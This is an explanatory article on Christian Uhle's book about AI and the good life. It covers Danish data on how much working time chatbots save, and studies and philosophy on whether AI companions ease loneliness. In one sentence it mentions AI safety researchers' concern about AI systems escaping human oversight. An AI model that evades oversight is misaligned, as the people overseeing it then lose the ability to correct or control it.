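# Christian Uhle on artificial intelligence in German-language media

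## Uhle, his 2024 book and the record of his appearances

Christian Uhle, born in 1988, is a philosopher in Berlin who writes and speaks for a general audience about the meaning of life. In October 2024, S. Fischer published his book on artificial intelligence. Its subject is the good life, meaning what makes a life worth living as distinct from what makes it convenient.

Uhle studied philosophy and physics at the University of Münster and then took a master's in philosophy at Humboldt University in Berlin, according to The Org's career profile *Christian Uhle*. He has done research at the Institut für ökologische Wirtschaftsforschung, an institute for ecological economics, and at the environmental consultancy adelphi. Since 2015 he has also worked independently, giving talks, running workshops for organisations and offering individuals room for philosophical reflection. He advised "Streetphilosophy",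 a series on the Franco-German television channel Arte. In 2023 he began teaching at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) on how digitalisation and AI affect meaning in life, the theme of his 2024 book.

### The book and its reception

In *Künstliche Intelligenz und echtes Leben*, Uhle (2024) asks about "ein besseres Leben", a better life. S. Fischer presents the book abroad as *Artificial Intelligence and Real Life*, and its wording there is whether AI can help people lead a meaningful life. It has sold translation rights to a Vietnamese publisher. The two questions can have different answers, since an assistant that answers letters and books appointments might make life easier, and in that sense better, without adding any meaning to it.

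Uhle approaches the question through AI promises, meaning claims that an AI product will improve people's lives. S. Fischer's description of the book lists three: smart apps will leave more time for what matters, online dating will connect people, and AI will offer relief and support around the clock. Online dating predates today's chatbots, so the book covers more than the latest language models.

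The description also names the technologies Uhle has in mind. One is personal AI, an assistant that knows its user and accompanies them through everyday tasks, which S. Fischer expected in 2024 to arrive in the near future. The description also lists virtual partners, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or romantic partners, and the Internet of Things, in which everyday objects and surroundings are connected to networks so that they can sense and respond. S. Fischer regards the latter two as no longer niche.

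The publisher gives a guarded answer, saying that Uhle looks for where AI opens up a more fulfilling life and where it leads people astray. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology at KIT, is more definite in his endorsement of the German edition. He reads Uhle as saying that AI can and will contribute to a good and even "analogue" life, provided people use it properly. The claim depends almost entirely on that condition, and Grunwald does not explain what proper use would be. Because he works at the institution where Uhle teaches, and endorsements are meant to sell books, his is better evidence of the book's conclusion than of its quality.

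S. Fischer quotes three reviews. Vera Linß, speaking on "Studio 9", a programme on the public radio station Deutschlandfunk Kultur, called the book very inspiring and said it helps get the debate going. In the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*, Marie-Luise Goldmann wrote that Uhle dissects prominent promises about AI in an entertaining and unbiased way and weighs whether they could make the world better. Ulla Jürgensonn of the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger* praised the book's clear explanation of complex matters and its "pleasantly calm" tone.

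The publisher chose these three extracts, so their praise is unsurprising. They mostly concern Uhle's manner. None includes a promise that he examined and found sound, or an objection to a step in his reasoning.

### Appearances on AI

Uhle's only confirmed appearance on AI was an evening in the "Philosophisches Café" series at the Literaturhaus Hamburg, moderated by the philosopher Wolfram Eilenberger. The audience could attend in person or pay six euros for a livestream. The announcement, listed in the events guide Rausgegangen as *Philosophisches Café*, is undated, but it describes the AI book as Uhle's latest, which suggests a date near or after the book's publication.

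The podcast "KI verstehen" ("Understanding AI") released an episode with the same title as the book on 10 October 2024, the day after the book's publication. The episode's page lists no guest, and the shared title alone does not establish that Uhle took part.

The organiser chose "Why AI - and why not?" as the opening question for the Hamburg evening. The announcement, written by the organiser and not by Uhle, puts "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks. It begins with general questions about what characterises machine intelligence, which rules and even values it follows, and whether the recent advances are as groundbreaking as they seem. It then turns to Uhle's own concern, the opportunities and dangers of AI in everyday life, with questions about whether the promises of AI answer to a human longing for meaning and for an understanding of the world, and whether AI offers a way out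 of the "hamster wheels of everyday life". The organiser closes by offering an evening on the possible meaning and possible nonsense of AI, probably a play on the German words *Sinn* and *Unsinn*.

The announcement on Rausgegangen mentions control once, in a question about how people can make these technologies their own without being controlled by them. Alongside the hamster wheels, this reads as a worry about habit and dependence, whereas AI safety researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean AI systems escaping human oversight. The organiser also mentions a fear that AI will further disenfranchise people, but doesn't say who would lose power to whom. Neither the announcement nor S. Fischer's description of the book mentions regulation or corporate power.

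## Does AI give people more time?

Uhle's publisher, S. Fischer, mentions the promise of saved time in one line of its description of his book. It calls such promises "glittering", which suggests doubt, but it doesn't give Uhle's verdict on this one or include anything from him on paid work or effort. The description treats relief as a separate promise, and people can get relief without saving time. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a difficult letter may find the job less unpleasant but still spend just as long on it, because the draft needs correcting.

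In the German description of Uhle's book, the extra time is for "das Wesentliche", meaning what really matters. This assumes that people will hand over to AI the tasks that matter less than whatever they do instead. That is a safe assumption for expense claims, but less so for a teacher's comments on a pupil's essay or a letter to a friend, where the effort is part of the point and losing it may outweigh the time saved.

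A time-saving tool improves a person's life only if it saves more time than they spend setting it up and checking its work. They must also be free to decide how to use that time, and choose something better than the task they gave up. If people fill every saved minute with more of the same work, they stay in the "hamster wheels" mentioned by the organiser of Uhle's Hamburg evening.

S. Fischer does not claim that the connected surroundings of the Internet of Things save time, though they might save a little. A heating system that adjusts itself saves its owner a few minutes, which the owner can keep because no employer has a claim on them. However, the owner also has to install the system, update it and deal with its faults.

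### How much time chatbots save at work

The most detailed evidence on paid work comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimate that AI chatbots save an average of 3% of working time. That is 72 minutes in a 40-hour week, or about 14 minutes per working day.

Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Emilie Vestergaard, of the University of Copenhagen, worked with Denmark's national statistics office. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they invited 115,000 workers to complete a survey through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. About 25,000 gave complete answers each time. All worked in one of 11 occupations in which chatbots have obvious uses, including accountancy, journalism, teaching, office work and software development. The paper was revised in March 2026 under a new title, *Still Waters,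 Rapid Currents*, and this version describes the design in full.

Only about a fifth of those invited replied, and people who like AI might have been more likely to do so. To check for this, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the incentives for taking part, and found no sign that willingness to answer had skewed the results. They then linked each person's answers to the Danish tax authorities' monthly register of earnings and hours, so the data on pay and hours did not depend on anyone's memory, but the time savings are the workers' own estimates.

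The economists compared changes in pay and hours among chatbot users after ChatGPT launched in November 2022 with changes among similar workers who did not use chatbots. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed gap between the groups, such as users having always earned more. It assumes that without chatbots, pay and hours would have changed in the same way in both groups. This cannot be proved, but before the launch, pay and hours had changed in similar ways among workers whose employers later took different approaches to chatbots.

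A saving of 3% is small compared with the results of experiments. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) cites improvements of 15–40% in writing and coding tasks. The figures can be reconciled because experiments measure single tasks, which take up only part of a working week. For example, if an office worker spends four hours a week writing and a chatbot cuts that by 30%, the worker saves 72 minutes, or 3% of a 40-hour week.

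The average also covers very different workers. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 41% of workers had tried them at work and only 7% used them daily, according to Humlum and Vestergaard. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided a company version and trained staff, 93% had tried them and 28% used them daily. In those workplaces, 19% reported saving more than an hour a day, so they have good reason to believe the promise that AI saves time.

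### What happens to the saved time

Most users put at least some of it back into work. Among chatbot users, 85% told Humlum and Vestergaard that they put saved time into other job tasks, and about 30% spent more time on the very tasks that the chatbot had sped up. Fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. (The shares overlap, so workers could evidently give more than one answer.)

The register data also suggest that users took little of the saved time as leisure. If they had used the whole 3% saving to shorten their working week, their recorded hours would have fallen by 3% compared with those of non-users. Humlum and Vestergaard found an average effect of about zero and could rule out anything larger than 2%, or 48 minutes of a 40-hour week. Some of the saving could still go unrecorded, for instance if a salaried employee goes home a quarter of an hour early. But the survey would probably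 have picked up much of that as leisure, and few workers reported any.

The gain did not raise workers' pay either. The effect on earnings was about zero, with the same 2% limit, even among people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains. According to the abstract of a later version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the result also holds for early adopters, who had the most time to benefit.

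Humlum and Vestergaard found no sign that employers used the time saved to get by with fewer people. Staffing and wage bills changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. It is unclear whether those employers sold or earned more, because the Danish data on company finances stop in 2022. The economists cite Yotzov and colleagues (2026), who found that many firms in Germany, the United States, Britain and Australia had adopted generative AI but few perceived much impact on jobs or productivity. The time may have gone into better work, which these records don't measure, or workers may have overestimated how much they had saved.

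Chatbots also create work, which offsets some of the time they save. Even where employers had not promoted chatbots, 12% of users said the tools had added to their workload. Where employers had promoted them, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks. Users might welcome some of this work, such as developing ideas with a chatbot's help. But reviewing the quality of AI output and dealing with ethics and compliance accounted for 35% of the new AI-related tasks, and fitting chatbots into the workplace accounted for about 26%.

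AI can take up the time of people who don't use it. Among teachers who had not used chatbots, 10% told Humlum and Vestergaard that they had new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of it. When a pupil saves an evening by having a chatbot write an essay, the teacher may lose part of an evening as a result. An average of the time users save leaves out this lost time, which is a serious gap in any claim that AI gives people in general more time.

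### Who decides

At work, the employer largely decides how saved time is used. A contract usually sets an employee's hours, and an employee who finishes early is expected to start on something else. Humlum and Vestergaard studied Danish workers in 11 occupations, most of whom negotiate with their employers every year and so are in a fairly good position to bargain over saved time. Yet they found no significant change in hours or pay in any of the occupations.

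The saving is harder to bargain over because it comes in small pieces. Fourteen minutes a day, scattered over several tasks, is too little to do much with, and other work easily fills it. But 72 minutes a week adds up to about 55 hours over 46 working weeks, or nearly seven eight-hour days. An employer who accepted the estimate could offer an extra week of holiday at full pay and still keep some of the gain. Employees could use that week for a trip, a course or looking after a relative. Without some such arrangement, employees with a better chatbot will mostly produce more in the same working week.

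In his endorsement of Uhle's book, Armin Grunwald includes the condition that people use AI properly. But an office clerk can use a chatbot carefully and skilfully and still have no say in how to spend the afternoon it frees up. Proper use would have to include the employer's decisions as well as the clerk's.

### Could later gains be larger?

The 2026 revision still draws on surveys from late 2023 and late 2024, and its records of pay and hours end in December 2024, so it does not test more capable systems. The main result is unchanged, but Humlum and Vestergaard interpret it differently. In 2025 they presented the small effects as a challenge to "narratives of imminent labor market transformation". In 2026 they argued that technology reorganises work well before it affects pay or hours.

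The best reply to a sceptic is that the gains may come later. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms that adopt a major new technology first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, so measured gains stay flat or dip before they rise. The new tasks in Denmark fit this pattern. Much of the work of fitting chatbots into a workplace should be temporary, and more reliable systems would need less checking. Humlum and Vestergaard are cautious about the idea, noting that many workers already report large benefits.

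However, the J-curve concerns how much people produce, and output can rise without shortening anyone's working week. If most users kept spending the time they saved on other tasks, they would work the same hours even if a chatbot saved them three times as much. A larger saving would still be easier to notice and to bargain over, since 9% of a 40-hour week is 3.6 hours, or nearly a free afternoon.

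*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* reports that earnings rose in occupations more exposed to language models, with little or no effect on unemployment. This could be consistent with the Danish result, because if chatbots raised pay for everyone in an occupation, a comparison of users with non-users would miss it. But exposure describes which tasks a language model could help with, and pay in exposed occupations may have risen for other reasons. Higher pay could let some people work fewer hours, though the finding does not show that they do.

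Some individuals have done well. Chatbot users in Denmark were more likely than non-users to change occupation, and Humlum and Vestergaard found that earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched than for other employed workers. People often change jobs for better pay, so chatbots may explain only part of this difference, and the switchers were too few to noticeably affect the average. Workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use also reported greater benefits, including more creativity and job satisfaction. For someone who works 40 hours a week, making those hours less tedious may be worth more than working 14 minutes less each day.

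The Danish surveys concern chatbots at work, but people would also use a personal AI in private life. The promise of more time is more plausible there, because a person who spends less time comparing insurance policies or booking appointments can keep the time they save. How much time they save depends on the household. Parents of small children spend much of their time on cooking, cleaning and childcare, and an assistant on a phone can do little of that.

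## Can AI bring people closer together?

In S. Fischer's description of Uhle's book, the promise of online dating is connection with other people, while the promise of AI is "Entlastung und Begleitung" around the clock. The publisher's English version has "relief and support", though *Begleitung* can also mean keeping someone company. A virtual partner could provide that company at any hour, but its user may still know no more people than before.

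The publisher's description does not give Uhle's view of what a virtual partner can offer or what it lacks, or of whether machines understand or feel anything.

The phrase "echtes Leben" (real life) in the book's title can also be read in two ways. Armin Grunwald's endorsement, which has an exclamation mark after "analogue", suggests that it means life away from screens. In that sense, an app helps if it gets people into the same room, and a virtual partner is almost by definition not part of real life. But *echt* also means genuine, and in that sense a weekly video call with a grandmother is more real than a dinner between two people who have no genuine connection. This meaning is more useful for judging virtual partners because it leaves open whether a relationship with one could be genuine.

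Online dating does fairly well on either reading. Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019), in *Disintermediating Your Friends*, found that about 39% of heterosexual couples in the United States who met in 2017 had met online. Many of these people would otherwise have met someone through friends or at work, so the figure doesn't show how much connection the apps added. Still, these couples did meet online, and they no longer need the software afterwards.

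Chatbots make the early stages of dating less reliable. In VU Magazine's *More and more people will fall in love with chatbots*, the philosopher Lisa Bastian discusses someone who has ChatGPT write a love letter. Bastian expects the letter to be fantastic. But a love letter also shows that the sender sat down and thought about the reader, and a generated one may mislead the reader about that. On a dating app, the reader has even less to judge by, since the messages may be all they know of the other person.

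### Does a virtual partner make people less lonely?

In *AI and emotions Artificial empathy*, an article for the Goethe-Institut, Kuhn calls AI companions a niche but growing phenomenon, with more than 20 million users in the United States in 2024, twice as many as a year earlier. A survey cited in Kronika's *Love in the Age of Its Digital Reproducibility* (2025) found that nearly one in five US adults had engaged in romantic exchanges with chatbots. The survey figure could include people who tried it once out of curiosity, and neither figure measures how many people regard a chatbot as their partner.

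Experiments can test whether a virtual partner makes its user feel better, but whether the relationship has any value beyond that feeling is a philosophical question.

On the first, the most encouraging evidence comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025). In one experiment, a session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, using a companion over a week consistently reduced loneliness. Participants underestimated how much it would help. The companion's conversational skill explained part of the effect, but making users feel heard mattered most.

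These results are good evidence of short-term relief but weaker evidence about a relationship that lasts for months. A conversation arranged by researchers is also a lower standard of human company than an evening with a close friend.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI report a longer trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal), which made nine groups of roughly 109 people. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

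In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness compared with text, though the advantage shrank among heavy users, and that personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones. In a later revision they detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so the earlier findings are a poor basis for advice on how to design a companion.

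The clearer pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less, whichever group they were in. But participants chose how much to use it, so this is only a correlation. Long conversations may have replaced time with friends, or lonely people may have had more reason to talk to the chatbot. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start only partly solves this, because a breakup in the second week, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot.

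The two papers make different comparisons, so they need not contradict each other. De Freitas and colleagues compared a companion with other ways of spending the time. Everyone in the trial by Fang and colleagues had a chatbot, so the trial could compare kinds of chatbot but could not show whether having one was better than having none. ChatGPT is also a general assistant, and most people who use it for a study have not chosen it as a partner. It is quite possible that a virtual partner makes a bad evening better but leaves its user about as lonely a month later.

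### Is there value beyond the feeling?

Even if a much longer trial found that virtual partners reduced loneliness as well as a good marriage does, it would only have measured how users felt. A woman who feels heard may give the same answers on a questionnaire whether or not anyone has heard her.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, including making a friend, while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to spend their lives plugged in, because they want to do certain things and not merely feel as if they were doing them. If that is right, some of the value of friendship lies outside the friends' experience.

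Someone who believes that only experiences matter will reject this and think that a pleasant enough virtual partner lacks nothing. That is a respectable philosophical position, but a trial that measures loneliness could not show that it is true.

A relationship can also be valuable without relieving loneliness. A man who cares for his father through a long illness may become more miserable and isolated, yet be right to think the relationship is one of the most valuable in his life. If trials found that virtual partners did nothing for loneliness, that alone wouldn't mean that relationships with them are worthless.

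People inside Nozick's experience machine believe that their friends are real, while most users of a virtual partner know that they are talking to software. Deception is therefore not the main objection to virtual partners. People get a great deal from reading novels and writing letters to the dead without being deceived, and a user might similarly value a chatbot as a place to rehearse a difficult conversation or describe their day.

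Users of virtual partners seem to lack someone to whom they matter. A friend who visits them in hospital chooses to give up an afternoon. A virtual partner has no other plans, so its constant availability, though attractive, isn't evidence that the user matters to it. The user also can't do much for it in return, such as cook for it or help it through a bad year, and for many people being needed is a large part of what makes a relationship meaningful.

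A person who has matched with someone online but not met them is also attached mostly to an image, and Kronika asks how different an AI partner is. The difference may be small for the first few weeks. But the match can turn out to be funnier or more selfish than the image, and may want something the other person hadn't planned. The attachment then has to adjust to the real person or end. The maker of a virtual partner can program it to disagree, but its user can usually change the settings or start again.

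Bastian is more open to such relationships, telling VU Magazine that people may have to accept that a relationship with an AI "can be just as meaningful" as one between people. The case for this is stronger if meaning depends on a relationship's effect on the user's life than if it depends on both sides caring. If talking to a chatbot helps a widower start painting again, that change in his life is real regardless of what the chatbot is.

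In *Large Language Lovers*, the blogger laurenphd describes a panel on AI companions where a philosopher took the opposite view to Bastian, holding that human relationships have a greater sense of felt meaning. But felt meaning is a feeling, and a better chatbot might one day produce as much of it. The post also suggests that the experience may come from engaging with a genuine agent. That is a firmer basis for the objection, because a chatbot does not become an agent by imitating one more convincingly.

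### Would it matter if the machine could feel?

Whether a chatbot could care about its user depends partly on whether it could feel anything. Weber-Guskar devotes a chapter to this question in *Gefühle der Zukunft*, a German philosophy book on emotions and AI. The chapter is based on the difference between the function of emotions and the experience of them. Computer models of emotion deal with function. A system using one might recognise that its user is sad and respond more gently. Experience concerns consciousness, meaning whether having an emotion feels like anything to the machine.

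A chatbot can provide some kinds of support without feeling anything. If it remembers that its user's brother died in March and that anniversaries are hard, it can give sensible advice about how to spend the day. In a practical sense, it understands the situation. But if the user wants someone to be sorry about the brother's death, the chatbot would lack the feeling they wanted from it.

If a machine did have feelings, this objection would no longer apply, but a more serious one would. Customers expect a virtual partner to be available at any hour, put up with their moods and never leave. That is convenient in software, but a being with feelings would have a claim to time of its own and to the freedom to refuse. Its owner could also delete it. The more a virtual partner could really love its user, the harder it would be for companies to justify selling it. Weber-Guskar includes a section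 on why people should not try to develop feeling machines.

### People with no company to lose

Most of these objections compare a virtual partner with a good human relationship, which many lonely people do not have. A housebound woman of ninety whose friends have died usually has no one else to talk to at two in the morning, so she gives up no friendship by talking to a chatbot. If it makes her feel better, that is a real benefit, and it would be strange to deny her that benefit because the chatbot cannot love her.

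laurenphd describes a panel of two psychologists and a philosopher who agreed that AI companions are a boon for people who otherwise have no community. At least two of them also thought human relationships were better in various ways. These views are compatible, because an AI companion can be worse than a human friend but still much better than having no one.

The argument is weaker for a lonely 19-year-old student, who has no company to lose this month but might have plenty in a year. A virtual partner could give the student practice and some confidence, but it could also relieve the discomfort that would have led them to go to a choir rehearsal. A useful trial for young users would therefore track how many friends they make over a year or more, as well as how lonely they feel.

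Providers have no strong reason to make their customers need them less. An AI partner that encouraged the student to go to choir might serve the student better but earn less for a company that charges by the month. One researcher quoted in *Verliebt in einen Bot*, an article on the South Tyrolean news site stol.it, opposes a ban on the technology but wants professionally supervised training and better moderation. The researcher adds that ethical AI is expensive for companies and brings them no benefit unless regulation pushes them towards it.

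Bastian pointed out to VU Magazine that chatbots already talk to lonely old people, and that societies turn to technology because they are unwilling or unable to do everything they are responsible for. The difference between unwilling and unable matters a lot for the woman of ninety. A chatbot can talk to her at two in the morning without displacing anyone, because no care service can send a visitor then. But a council can pay for someone to visit her in the afternoon, and it might stop doing so if it counted the chatbot as company.
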